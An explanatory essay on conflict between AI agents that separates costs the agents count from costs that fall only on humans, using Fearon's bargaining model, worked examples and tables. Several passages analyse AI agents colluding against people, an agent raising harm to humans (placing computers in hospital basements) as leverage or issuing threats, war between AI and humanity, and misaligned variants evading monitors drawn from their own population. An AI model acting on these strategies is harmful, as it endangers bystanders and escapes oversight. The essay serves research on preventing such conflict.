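# Conflict between AI agents that is costly to the agents, and conflict that is costly only to humans

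## Two ways to judge what a conflict costs

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals with some independence, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents increasingly deal with one another as well as with people, and their goals sometimes conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) noted that groups of advanced agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. Such agents can come into conflict over money, computing power, land or control of infrastructure, and some researchers worry that disputes between far more capable systems could end in something like war.

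A common reply is that war is wasteful, and that very capable agents would find some way around the waste. The reply is a good one as far as it goes, but it covers only the losses that the agents themselves count. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence of posts from the Center on Long-Term Risk, separated those losses from the ones that people count. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what human minds can do.)

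A conflict is costly to the agents when there is an attainable outcome that every agent in the dispute prefers to the conflict. It is costly to humans when it destroys or endangers things they value, so that they would prefer an attainable alternative. An outcome is attainable if the parties could bring it about between them, even if it is a deal they would have trouble trusting each other to keep. If such deals were excluded, a war between two agents that both prefer peace but cannot bind themselves to it would not count as costly to them, which would be odd.

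### The puzzle of war

The idea that capable parties should avoid costly fights comes from the study of war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) wrote that the central puzzle about war is that wars are costly and yet recur. Both sides know in advance that a war will be costly. They could in principle agree now to whatever division of territory or power they expect the war to produce, and keep what it would have destroyed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, described what the two sides are dividing as a pie. Fighting shrinks the pie by destroying resources, so there is usually some division of the original pie that would have given each side more than it ends up with. He called this the inefficiency puzzle of war.

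Fearon sorted the usual explanations for war into three types. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs. They may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or they may be rational, weigh all the costs and risks, and fight anyway. His article covers only the third type, although he thought that wars in which other people bear the costs were very important in practice.

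Most historians and political scientists who study war hold that leaders wanted many or most wars, seeing them as a costly but worthwhile gamble. Fearon argued that showing that fighting looked attractive is not enough to explain why rational leaders go to war. Scholars tended to assume a deadlock, in which no settlement exists that both sides prefer to war. Fearon thought this assumption was widespread and wrong. He argued that rational states do have such settlements available under very broad conditions, and that their failure to reach one needs explaining.

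He noted that his argument holds unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake, "as a consumption good". This exception is harder to dismiss for AI agents than for governments, because AI agents' preferences come from training and need not resemble those of any government.

### Expected utility, efficiency and the moment of judgement

"Rational" has a thin meaning in this literature. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post of the 2022 sequence, takes rational and intelligent actors to be those that maximise expected utility. A utility is a number that records how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. If an action can lead to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

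p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and the agent picks the action for which this sum is largest. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a paper of 1996 on bargaining between computer programs, gave a small example. They assumed that a designer would build an agent to prefer a 51% chance of $100 to a sure $50, since 0.51 × 100 = 51. That assumes an agent for which each further dollar is worth as much as the last. A more cautious agent would have a utility function that flattens out, and would take the sure money.

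Under the formula, an agent can assign utility to anything, including paperclips, a rival's misery or the welfare of every person on Earth, and it is equally rational in each case. So when someone argues that rational agents would avoid a costly war, "costly" can only mean costly by the agents' own utilities.

Suppose two agents dispute 100 units of some good. Each has an even chance of winning a fight for all of it, and each loses 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. If utility equals the net number of units gained, each agent expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from the fight, compared with 50 from an equal split.

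Economists describe the comparison using Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no alternative makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The test does not measure fairness or total benefit. Giving all 100 units to one agent is efficient, because any change would hurt that agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein explained that designers of self-interested agents use this criterion rather than the sum of everyone's benefits because no such agent would accept less for itself merely to raise the total.

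Why the fight in the example is inefficient also depends on when one judges it. Beforehand (*ex ante*), each side can expect 40 units from fighting, so both would do better with the equal split of 50. If the first agent then wins, it has 90 units, more than the split would have given it, and the loser is down 10. The fight is still inefficient afterwards (*ex post*), because both would have been better off if they had reached the same result without fighting, with 100 for the winner and nothing for the loser. Fearon built his puzzle on ex post inefficiency. He pointed out that war is always inefficient ex post as long as both sides bear some cost, however small the cost and however large the prize.

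The ex ante and ex post judgements usually agree. If every possible result of a fight is worse for both sides than the same result without the damage, then both would be better off ex ante with a peaceful lottery that has the same odds as the fight. But the judgements can differ. Suppose two cautious agents settle a dispute by a fight that destroys nothing and that each is equally likely to win. Fighting is a mistake ex ante, because both would have preferred a sure half to an even chance of all or nothing. Ex post, no other outcome is better for both, because the winner already has everything. Clifton defines costly conflict by the ex post test, under which a conflict is costly if all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one that obtains. But agents have to decide whether to fight before they know who will win, so only the ex ante comparison can influence their decision.

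The test for the agents requires unanimity, so a conflict counts as not costly if even one agent does better by fighting than it would under any alternative. The test for humans depends only on what humans prefer. Adding humans to the list of parties and applying the Pareto test to the larger group hardly closes this gap, because an alternative that leaves one agent worse off is still not an improvement for everyone, however many people it would save. Adding humans would make an efficient fight inefficient only where the agents are exactly indifferent between fighting and some alternative.

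### The two claims of 2022

The 2022 sequence examines when technical work aimed specifically at conflict between AGIs would do any good beyond work on making AI more capable or better aligned with its overseers. By default, it uses "conflict" to mean conflict that is costly "by our lights", meaning by human standards. Its example is a war that destroys resources that would otherwise go into things people value. It says such wars will probably be costly for the AGIs too, but that "this is not a logical necessity".

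They write that AGIs will fail to avoid conflict by default only if at least one of two claims is true. The first, *Conflict isn't Costly*, is that "there don't exist outcomes that all of the disputant AGIs would prefer to conflict". The second, *Capabilities aren't Sufficient*, is that being capable enough to get into a conflict that is costly to them doesn't make AGIs capable enough to avoid it.

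In any conflict between AI agents that people would rather have done without, either some attainable outcome was better for every agent involved, or none was. If none was, the agents had no shared reason to stop, and *Conflict isn't Costly* is true of that case. If there was such an outcome, the agents were able to start a fight that hurt them all but lacked what they needed to stay out of it, so *Capabilities aren't Sufficient* is true of that case. If both claims were false of every conflict that AI agents could get into, the agents would have both the reason and the ability to avoid each one, and there would be nothing to worry about by default.

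This works only if "capable" is read broadly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither betray. Each player is able to cooperate, but they have no way to bind themselves jointly. Clifton also includes cases in which agents can bind themselves very well and commit to incompatible demands. *Capabilities aren't Sufficient* therefore covers everything that can prevent a group of agents from reaching an outcome they would all prefer, and part of the argument's force comes from that breadth.

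The division is still useful because the two claims call for different remedies. Better means of cooperating may help where the agents miss an outcome that they would all prefer. Where there is no such outcome, only different preferences would help. The optimistic reply to worries about AI conflict addresses just one of the claims. Its boldest version holds that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. Allan Dafoe called this the "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis," according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. If the hypothesis is right, *Capabilities aren't Sufficient* is false for such systems, but *Conflict isn't Costly* could still be true.

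Both claims could be true, each of different conflicts. Neither establishes that work on conflict is worthwhile. According to the paper, that also depends on whether making AI do what its overseers want would already prevent the conflicts that no overseer would endorse.

### Four cases

With two yardsticks there are four possible combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| Costly to | Example | Reason |
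|---|---|---|
| Agents and humans | Two AI systems fight over a region's power stations and wreck a third of them. | Each system would have preferred a share of the intact stations. People lose their electricity. |
| Humans only | An agent that wants nothing except its rival's failure attacks the network on which the rival runs. Hospitals use the same network. | Whatever is better for the rival is worse for the attacker, so no outcome suits both better. Patients come to harm. |
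| Agents only | The pricing agents of two shops undercut each other until neither shop makes a profit. | Both agents would prefer high prices. Shoppers pay less. |
| Neither | Two agents play a match for a prize that only one of them can win. | One agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, and nobody else loses anything. |

Most writing about AI conflict concerns the top row. The usual example is a "flash war", a war between AI systems that breaks out and escalates faster than people can react and leaves everyone, including the systems, worse off. The reply that capable agents avoid waste is strongest here, because agents and humans want the same thing.

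The price war shows that conflict between agents can be good for people. Hammond and colleagues treat the opposite outcome, in which pricing systems learn to stop competing and together keep prices up at customers' expense, as a failure in its own right. They call this kind of unwanted cooperation collusion. So a tool that only makes agents better at reaching deals that suit them is not necessarily good for anyone else. According to a footnote in the 2022 sequence, better cooperation between AIs could help them collude against humans. The phrase "human lights" is also loose, because the owners of the two shops are human too, and they lose money in the price war. "Costly to humans" has to mean costly on some overall view of human interests. People will sometimes disagree about that view, but they should disagree little about the gravest cases, such as wars that ruin whole regions.

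The optimistic reply does not apply at all to conflict that is costly only to humans. The table illustrates this kind of conflict with spite, the clearest example but also an extreme one.

### A difference in kind and a difference in degree

Humans and agents can judge a conflict differently in two ways. They differ in kind when humans would much prefer another attainable outcome, but no attainable outcome would be better for all the agents. They differ in degree when some attainable outcome would be better for all the agents, but missing it would hurt them only a little and hurt humans a great deal.

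Suppose the fight in the earlier dispute over 100 units costs each agent 1 unit instead of 10, but does damage that people would value at 1,000. Each agent now expects 49 from fighting. An equal split is still better for both, so the conflict is costly by the agents' own standards and *Conflict isn't Costly* is false of it. But an agent that stands to lose one unit has no reason to give up more than one unit to prevent the fight. It will not accept a share of 48 to avoid fighting, or agree to an inspection of its workings or a delay to draft a treaty if these would cost it two units. People would have given up hundreds of units to prevent the fight, but the agents do not take people's losses into account.

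A conflict can be costly to the agents in the strict sense and still give us almost no reason to expect them to avoid it. This is because the strict definition counts any cost, however small, while the agents' behavior depends on how large the cost is.

The same pattern appears in human history among the leaders Fearon set aside, who benefit from a war while others bear its costs. These leaders may lose something in a war, so they have some reason to prevent one, but much less than the people who will die in it.

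The difference in degree is probably the more important of the two. Clifton calls cases in which conflict is literally costless for one agent "prima facie quite unlikely" and places them at the far end of a spectrum of conflict-prone preferences, meaning preferences that shrink the set of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. Agents further along the spectrum still have something to lose by fighting, but they have less, so an obstacle to agreement that would not have mattered between more peaceable agents may be enough to set them fighting. *Conflict isn't Costly* can therefore be false but nearly true, and when it is nearly true, small failures of capability do more harm. The sequence predicts that disagreements about its subject will mostly concern how likely and how large various conflicts are, and hardly ever what is logically possible.

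### Difficulties in the wording

In the second post, Clifton introduces the cases in which fighting does not hurt the agents by writing that conflict can be rational if it "isn't costly for at least one agent". He takes this to mean that there is no outcome all parties prefer to conflict, but the two conditions are different.

Suppose two agents have even odds of winning a fight over 100 units, and fighting costs the first agent nothing and the second 20 units. The first then expects 50 units from fighting and the second expects 30, so both would prefer a settlement that gives the first 60 and the second 40. The first agent can demand more than half because it loses nothing by fighting, and the second can accept less than half because it would still get more than it expects from a fight. A settlement is therefore possible even when fighting costs one of the agents nothing.

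The inference also fails in the other direction, because there may be no outcome that all the agents prefer to the fight even when none of them likes the fight best. For example, suppose two stubborn agents each value the fight at 0, their own preferred settlement at +10 and the other's at −20, and would rather fight than accept anything in between. Each would much rather have its own settlement than fight, but no settlement is better than the fight for both. A lottery between the two settlements doesn't help. An agent accepts it only if its own settlement has a probability p such that 10p − 20(1 − p) is at least 0, so p must be at least two thirds, and the two agents' probabilities can't both be that high because they sum to 1. If "not costly for an agent" is read very strictly, to mean that the agent ranks the fight above every attainable alternative, then it does follow that no outcome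 is better for everyone. But the stubborn pair shows that this can also be true without any such agent. The argument of the sequence rests on there being no outcome that all the agents prefer, so that is the condition to keep, and the definition of cost by the agents' lights uses it.

The other problem looks like a slip, which is easy to make when a claim's name contains a negation. After describing these cases, Clifton writes that "Conflict isn't Costly is false". But by the sequence's definition, *Conflict isn't Costly* is true in exactly these cases, and the argument makes sense only if "false" is changed to "true".

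A related uncertainty concerns prizes that nobody can divide. Clifton's example is a holy site that two countries both want. In a footnote, he maintains that if rational agents fight over such a prize because nothing could compensate the loser, the conflict is not inefficient for them. It would then be costly only to humans. In the body of the same post, however, he uses the holy site to illustrate an inability to make binding promises. The two countries might like to draw lots for the site, but the loser of the draw would have no reason to give way. On that description, both countries prefer another outcome to fighting, so the conflict is costly to the agents. Powell argues more generally that because fighting is costly, there are always agreements that both sides prefer to it, even over an indivisible prize, but that the sides cannot commit themselves to such an agreement. His view seems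 better wherever lots are possible. A war gives each side some chance of winning the site, and a draw with the same odds would give them the same chances without the losses of fighting. A dispute over something indivisible is therefore weak evidence that the agents lose nothing by fighting.

Clifton cautions that defining conflict by inefficiency does not single out especially bad conflicts. Two agents that waste an afternoon haggling and two agents that devastate a continent have both reached inefficient outcomes. He mentions agents that follow a bargaining rule proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and that give up some of the possible gains but avoid disaster. Under the definition these agents have failed, even though they have done nearly everything humans could ask of them. Judging how bad a conflict is requires looking at what it destroys and who valued it.

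### Other meanings of "conflict"

The idea that a conflict is a situation with no mutually acceptable deal is older than the debate about AGI. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied pairs of agents that each want to bring the world into one of a set of acceptable states. The agents can agree on a joint plan and draw lots over who performs which part. A deal is individually rational if it leaves neither agent with negative utility. The negotiation set contains the deals that are both individually rational and Pareto optimal, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an encounter a conflict when this set is empty.

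They illustrate the idea with coloured blocks in numbered slots on a table, where picking up or putting down a block costs one unit. In the simplest conflict, one agent wants the white block on top of the black one and the other wants the black block on top of the white one, so no arrangement satisfies both.

An encounter in which both goals can be achieved together is more instructive. The white block stands in slot 1 and the black block in slot 2. One agent wants the white block in slot 2 and the other wants the black block in slot 1, each resting on another block rather than on the table. Either agent alone could achieve its goal in two operations by using the other's block as a base. To satisfy both, the agents have to fetch two grey blocks to serve as bases, and the shortest plan takes eight operations, two for one agent and six for the other. If neither agent will do more work than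 it would have done alone, they will do at most four operations between them, so no deal is acceptable and the encounter is a conflict. Now suppose that achieving its goal is worth 3 operations to one agent and 6 to the other. Together they would do up to nine, one more than the plan needs. They can share this gain equally by drawing lots for the two roles, with the agent that values its goal less taking the two-operation role seven times out of eight. Its expected work is then 2 × 7/8 + 6 × 1/8 = 2.5 operations, so it gains 0.5. The other agent's expected work is 5.5 operations, so it also gains 0.5. The blocks, goals and available operations are the same in both cases, so whether there is a conflict depends on how much each agent values its goal.

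It also depends on which deals the agents may consider. Even agents whose goals contradict each other can cooperate up to a point, then toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. In one example, the agents want the same block moved to different slots, but both want a nearby stack of two blocks reversed. Each goal is worth 8 to its agent but would cost 10 to achieve alone, so neither agent would act alone. If they reverse the stack together at a cost of 2 each, then toss a coin to decide who moves the block at a further cost of 2, each has an expected gain of ½ × (8 − 2) − 2 = 1, even though their goals still conflict.

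An empty negotiation set closely resembles *Conflict isn't Costly*, with two differences. First, when Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents fail to agree, the world stays as it was, so there is no destruction to avoid. Second, their negotiations include no bystanders, and they measure outcomes only by the agents' own standards.

Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" in nearly the opposite sense. They define it as any Pareto-inefficient outcome in a mixed-motive setting, where the agents' goals overlap but are not identical. They acknowledge that people often use the word more narrowly. Their definition covers wars and lawsuits, but also overfishing and races between governments to relax their laws, where nobody attacks anybody. It excludes settings in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because no outcome there is inefficient. They call failures between agents with the same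 goal miscoordination.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for cases where the agents missed a deal that would have suited them both, whereas Zlotkin and Rosenschein use it for cases where no such deal exists. Under the 2025 definition, every conflict is therefore costly by the agents' own standards. That suits research on helping agents cooperate, and Hammond and colleagues also suggest training agents to be less vengeful and less inclined to see every dispute as zero-sum. But their definition excludes a fight that harms people when no other outcome would suit all the fighters better. Such a fight isn't miscoordination either, since the agents' goals differ, or collusion, since the agents aren't cooperating.

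## How costs enter the decision to fight

A short calculation underlies Fearon's claim that rational states nearly always have some deal they prefer to war. It also shows which costs can deter an agent from fighting, and how strongly. The numbers used here are hypothetical.

### The bargaining range

Two agents, A and B, dispute a prize. Fearon sets the value of the prize at 1, so in any division A gets a share x between 0 and 1, and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. For now, both agents are assumed to be risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average result.

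A expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA from fighting, which is p − cA. It therefore prefers any share above p − cA to a fight. B expects 1 − p − cB, so it prefers a deal whenever 1 − x is more than that, which means whenever x is below p + cB. Both sides prefer a division to fighting if

p − cA < x < p + cB

and these divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is (p + cB) − (p − cA) = cA + cB. With p = 0.5 and both costs at 0.1, A's share can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If A is stronger and p = 0.8, its share can lie between 0.7 and 0.9. A's strength moves the range but does not change its width, which depends only on the costs.

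Because the prize is worth 1 by definition, cA and cB measure costs relative to the stakes. If a fight costs agent A 10 units, cA is 0.1 when the prize is worth 100 units to it and 0.001 when the prize is worth 10,000. Fearon points out that two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the model to war between AI systems and humanity. In this version, a fight destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes what is left. A then expects p(1 − d) and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d), so the range of shares for A that both sides would accept is d wide. If p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, and A's share can again lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Destruction counts in this version only if it reduces the prize, so a war that left the prize intact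 and ruined everything around it would have d = 0.

### An agent that enjoys fighting

Fearon assumes both costs are positive, but a bargaining range requires only that their sum be positive, as long as some division of the prize falls within it. Suppose A enjoys fighting and gains 0.05 from it (cA = −0.05), while B loses 0.1. With even odds, A expects 0.55 from a fight and B expects 0.40. Together they expect 0.95 from a prize worth 1, so a peaceful division that gives A between 0.55 and 0.60 makes both better off.

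A would rather fight than accept an equal split, but B can avoid the fight by offering A a larger share. If A takes 0.57 of the prize and B keeps 0.43, both do better than they would expect to do by fighting. So a fight that one side welcomes can still be wasteful for both, provided they can divide the prize. B is exactly as strong as A but ends up with less than half, because A minds fighting less.

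Here the ex ante and ex post judgements differ. If the two fight and A wins, A ends up with 1.05, more than it could have got from any division of the prize. If A loses, it has 0.05 and B has 0.90, and both would have preferred a division of 0.07 and 0.93. By Clifton's ex post test, the fight is costly to the agents if A loses. If A wins, it is costly to them only if B could have given A something on top of the prize.

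The range closes when A enjoys fighting as much as B dislikes it. At cA = −0.1, only one division is left, and it makes both agents indifferent between accepting it and fighting. If A enjoys fighting any more than that, no deal exists. A very strong agent may also want more than the whole prize. With p = 0.98 and cA = −0.05, A expects 1.03 from a fight, so B would have to add something from outside the dispute. States have done this. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) mention in *Causes of War*, a survey of the economic theory, that Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

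### One final demand

If A knows B's cost of fighting and can make a final demand, it demands a share just below p + cB, and B accepts without a fight. A's own cost does not affect this demand, but it matters when A does not know B's cost.

Fearon analysed this case with a model in which A makes one demand and B either accepts it or fights. The demand can be an act, such as occupying a piece of territory and leaving the other side to decide whether to go to war over it. The two agree on p, but only B knows cB. (B cannot settle the matter by announcing its cost, because whatever its cost is, it would like A to think that it hardly minds fighting.)

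Suppose A knows only that cB is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C. Write A's demand as p + k. B fights if its cost is below k, so the probability of a fight is k/C. A gets p + k if B accepts and expects p − cA if B fights, so on average A gets

(1 − k/C)(p + k) + (k/C)(p − cA) = p + k − k(k + cA)/C.

As k rises, this changes at the rate 1 − (2k + cA)/C, which reaches zero at k = (C − cA)/2. Hence

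A's best demand = p + (C − cA)/2

probability of a fight = (C − cA)/(2C)

for any cA between −C and C, as long as the demand does not exceed the whole prize.

Demanding slightly more brings A slightly more if B still accepts, but it also makes B slightly more likely to fight, in which case A would lose the difference between its demand and p − cA. A raises its demand until these two effects balance, which gives the formula. Fearon proved a general version for a broad class of beliefs about cB, in which, as in the uniform case, A runs some risk of war whenever its own cost is small enough. In the uniform case, A avoids all risk of war only if cA is at least C, the most that B could lose by fighting.

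The table shows the results for p = 0.5 and C = 0.2. The last two columns separate fights where no division would have suited both agents from fights where such a division existed but A did not propose it. Fearon's model does not cover negative costs, but the same derivation works for them.

| A's cost of fighting | A's demand | Probability of a fight | No deal existed | A deal existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
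| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| −0.1 | 0.65 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| −0.2 | 0.70 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When A is indifferent to fighting itself (cA = 0), a deal exists against practically every B it might face, but the two still fight half the time. At cA = −0.1, *Conflict isn't Costly* accounts for two thirds of the fights, because B's cost is too low for any payment to satisfy both sides. In the other third, a deal existed but A asked for too much. Clifton's argument that conflict-prone preferences make other obstacles to agreement more dangerous applies to the rows above cA = −0.1. As A's cost falls from 0.2 to 0, the probability of a fight rises from zero to one half, even though the uncertainty about B stays the same and a deal exists throughout.

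In the model, a more destructive war is not necessarily less likely. The probability of a fight can also be written as 1/2 − cA/(2C), so it depends on the ratio of cA to C. Halving both costs leaves the probability at 25%. If only C rises, from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability rises to 37.5%, because A now has more to gain by betting that B is afraid to fight.

A fight is less likely when A knows that B would lose at least a certain amount by fighting. Suppose A knows that cB lies between 0.05 and 0.25, a spread as wide as before but starting higher. With cA = 0.1, the probability of a fight falls from 25% to 12.5%. If L is the lowest cost B might have and W is the spread, the same derivation gives a probability of (W − L − cA)/(2W). A therefore risks a fight only when W is larger than cA + L, the narrowest that the bargaining range could be.

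### Losses that do not count

These formulas depend only on the prize, the odds, A's cost and A's beliefs about B's cost. If a fight would also destroy something that people value at ten times the prize, but neither agent cares about it, the agents fight just as often.

The row for cA = 0.1 shows how little an agent needs to gain to take such a risk. If A demanded 0.50, it would receive 0.50 with no risk of a fight. If it demands 0.55, it has a 75% chance of getting 0.55 and a 25% chance of a fight, from which it expects 0.40, so it receives 0.5125 on average. A therefore accepts a 25% chance of a fight for an average gain of 0.0125, or one eightieth of the prize. People lose the equivalent of ten prizes in a fight, so their average loss is 2.5 prizes, 200 times A's gain. A's demand would change only if A gave some weight to people's losses or had to bear part of them.

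Human losses affect the decision to fight when humans are one of the two parties, as in Goldstein's war between AI and humanity. They are then part of cB and widen the bargaining range, but the added deals are worse for humans. An AI system that knew how much people stood to lose could demand almost p + cB, so it could demand more if people feared greater losses.

This protection also weakens as the AI side becomes stronger. A's share cannot exceed 1, so when A is certain to win, the range runs only from 1 − cA to 1. If cA is 0.02, humans can keep at most 2% of the prize, no matter how much a war would harm them. Goldstein excludes such lopsided cases from his analysis. He notes that the costs of conflict shrink as one side's power becomes overwhelming, and compares this to people stepping on anthills.

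### Changing the assumptions

Fearon's result holds for risk-averse agents as well as risk-neutral ones, and risk aversion widens the range of divisions both sides would accept. Suppose both agents value a share x at √x, so that a sure half is worth about 0.71 to them and an even chance of everything is worth 0.5. With costs of 0.1 on this scale, each agent expects 0.4 from fighting and would accept any share above 0.16. A's share can then lie between 0.16 and 0.84, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for risk-neutral agents.

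In the final-demand problem, with C still at 0.2, A's best demand becomes 0.75. Even a B that loses nothing by fighting would accept the remaining quarter, so there is no risk of a fight. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that designers would build agents to value each dollar as much as the last, but such agents lack this protection. Agents that like gambles are worse still, because their bargaining range can vanish even when fighting is costly.

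The agents may also fail to reach a deal if the prize can only be divided into large pieces. If A can have only none, a third, two thirds or all of the prize, none of these shares falls between 0.4 and 0.6, and the two will fight although both would lose by it. Raising each agent's cost from 0.1 to 0.2 would bring a third and two thirds within range. When one agent enjoys fighting, the range is only 0.55 to 0.60, and even a prize that can be divided into twentieths has no division strictly inside it.

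Fearon thinks that disputes with no possible compromise are rarer than they look, because states can usually add a payment to the deal or link the dispute to other issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done to share out construction contracts. Baliga and Sjöström are less confident that a compromise can always be found. They cite arguments that pride or ideology can rule one out, and leave such cases out of their survey. How often such disputes arise between AI agents would depend on what the agents want and whether they accept anything in exchange.

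The calculations so far also use the same estimate of p for both agents. Suppose instead that A thinks its chance of winning is 0.65, B thinks A's chance is 0.40, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. A then wants at least 0.55 and B will concede at most 0.50, so they cannot agree. The range of possible deals shrinks by the difference between the two estimates. Costs of 0.1 each leave room for a deal until the estimates differ by 20 percentage points, while costs of 0.01 each leave room only until they differ by two. Fearon adds that rational opponents should realise that there is only one true probability, and therefore that some deal must exist, even if they cannot identify it.

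The percentages in the table depend most on the assumption of a single demand. If B makes the final demand instead, and knows A's cost, it can offer A just over p − cA, and A will accept. Fights then occur only where no deal exists, so at cA = 0.1 the risk falls from 25% to zero.

A mediator can achieve the same result without knowing B's cost. Baliga and Sjöström explain that when both sides know the odds and only the costs are private, dividing the prize in proportion to strength is acceptable to both, because each gets its expected winnings without the costs of fighting. In the example, the mediator proposes an equal split, and B accepts it whatever its cost. So the 25% risk arises because A can exploit its position and is uncertain about B.

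The proportional split works only if neither agent enjoys the fight. If A does enjoy it, with cA = −0.05, A refuses an equal split. A mediator who knows this can propose 0.55 for A, which B will accept unless its own cost is below 0.05. The chance of a fight is then 25%, compared with 62.5% if A makes the demand itself, and no deal could have prevented those remaining fights. If only A knows how much it enjoys fighting, it has a reason to exaggerate.

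In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) looked for results that hold whatever bargaining procedure the two sides use. They found that uncertainty about the other side's costs can be relatively harmless, while uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. A strong side will not settle for an average share, but if claiming to be strong were enough to get a larger one, a weak side would make the same claim. According to Baliga and Sjöström, a strong side can therefore get more only by accepting some risk of war, and no bargaining procedure removes that risk entirely.

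Even when both sides want to use payments to keep the peace, the way a payment is proposed can affect whether they succeed. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2021) compares take-it-or-leave-it offers to pay with take-it-or-leave-it requests for payment. In its model, both sides have private information, so the size of the proposed payment affects what the other side believes about the proposer. Many different offers can lead to peace, but only a request can secure it, and only if the request is for one specific amount.

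AI agents might not take turns when they bargain. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, both agents can commit in advance to how they will bargain, and bargaining ends when they either agree or lock in incompatible demands. The post leaves out private information, so its agents can end up fighting without the uncertainty about costs that leads to fighting in Fearon's final-demand model.

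## Losses that fall on humans and not on the agents

In Fearon's final-demand problem, agent A ignores any losses a fight causes people. We can include those losses by having A treat part of them as its own.

### The weight on human losses

Suppose a fight between A and B would cost people h, in the same units as the prize, and that A gives their loss a weight w. At w = 0, A ignores people. At w = 1, it minds their loss as much as an equal loss of its own. Fighting then costs A cA + w × h, and putting this in place of cA gives

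probability of a fight = (C − cA − w × h)/(2C)

or zero, if the top line is negative. C is still the most that B could lose by fighting. The table keeps the earlier values (p = 0.5, cA = 0.1, C = 0.2) and adds a human loss of h = 0.4.

| Weight on human losses | A's demand | Probability of a fight | A's average share | People's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.5125 | 0.10 |
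| 0.1 | 0.53 | 15% | 0.5105 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.5000 | 0 |

On average, raising the weight A gives to human losses from 0 to 0.1 lowers A's payoff by 0.002 of the prize and people's losses by 0.04, twenty times as much. The risk disappears at a weight of 0.25, even though A then counts a human loss only a quarter as much as its own.

A stops risking a fight once the weight w reaches (C − cA)/h, so the weight needed falls as the losses to people grow. If people would lose ten times the value of the prize, a weight of 1% is enough. In this model, an AI that cared only slightly about people would avoid the fights that would harm them most.

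That is good news only while human losses are large compared with the agents' stakes. People can lose no more than they have. If the prize and the agents' losses from fighting grew a hundredfold while people's possible loss stayed the same, h would fall from 10 to 0.1, and the necessary weight would rise from 1% to 100%. A acts on its own estimate of h, so if it underestimates the harm by half, it behaves like an agent that cares half as much.

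Giving weight to human losses also helps agents overcome other obstacles to agreement, because it widens the bargaining range. If two agents each lose only 0.01 by fighting, they can agree as long as their estimates of A's chances differ by no more than 2 percentage points. If each also gives a weight of 0.1 to a human loss of 0.4, that limit rises to 10 points. One way to raise the weight is to build AI that tries to do what its overseers want, provided that the overseers care about the people who would be harmed.

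### The price of caring

A gives up very little in the table because A makes the final demand. If B makes it instead, and knows how much A minds a fight, B offers A just over p − cA − w × h. This formula gives 0.40 if A ignores harm to people, 0.36 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.30 at a weight of 0.25. At a weight of 1, A would accept almost nothing.

So each agent would rather the other were the one that cared about people. Suppose A ignores people and B gives them a weight of 0.25, and A knows this. B's total cost of fighting then lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so A demands 0.60 and B always accepts. If instead A gives people that weight and B ignores them, A demands only 0.50. People are equally safe in both cases, but each agent's share is smaller by a tenth of the prize when it is the one that cares.

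B may also be able to choose how much people would suffer. If B moved its computers into hospital basements and so raised h from 0.4 to 0.8, the least that A would accept with w = 0.25 would fall from 0.30 to 0.20. B could even threaten people when nothing else is in dispute, since A would give up as much as w times their loss to protect them. Such a threat would be pointless against an agent that ignores people. A's concern for people therefore exposes them to deliberate threats, even though it makes them safer from accidental harm. One proposed defence is a surrogate goal, an added concern meant to draw threats away from what really matters.

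Agents that care about people may also become less common over time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave some share to people and misaligned ones leave nothing, so the misaligned ones spread unless their expected penalties are at least that share. If aligned variants leave people 5% and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones, the monitors must take at least 10% of what each caught variant holds to prevent this spread.

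Misaligned variants are harder to stop if the monitors come from the same AI population, because misaligned monitors catch none of them. Suppose the expected penalty is 10% when nearly all the variants are aligned. Misaligned variants then die out if they start as less than half of the population, and take over if they start as more. How much this matters depends on whether AI systems multiply by hoarding resources. At present developers decide which models to keep, and Mohseni counts it as a penalty when a developer retires a model or a customer stops using it. Ordinary commercial pressure could therefore be enough to stop misaligned models from spreading, as long as developers and customers can tell which models are misaligned.

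### Leaders who don't pay for their wars

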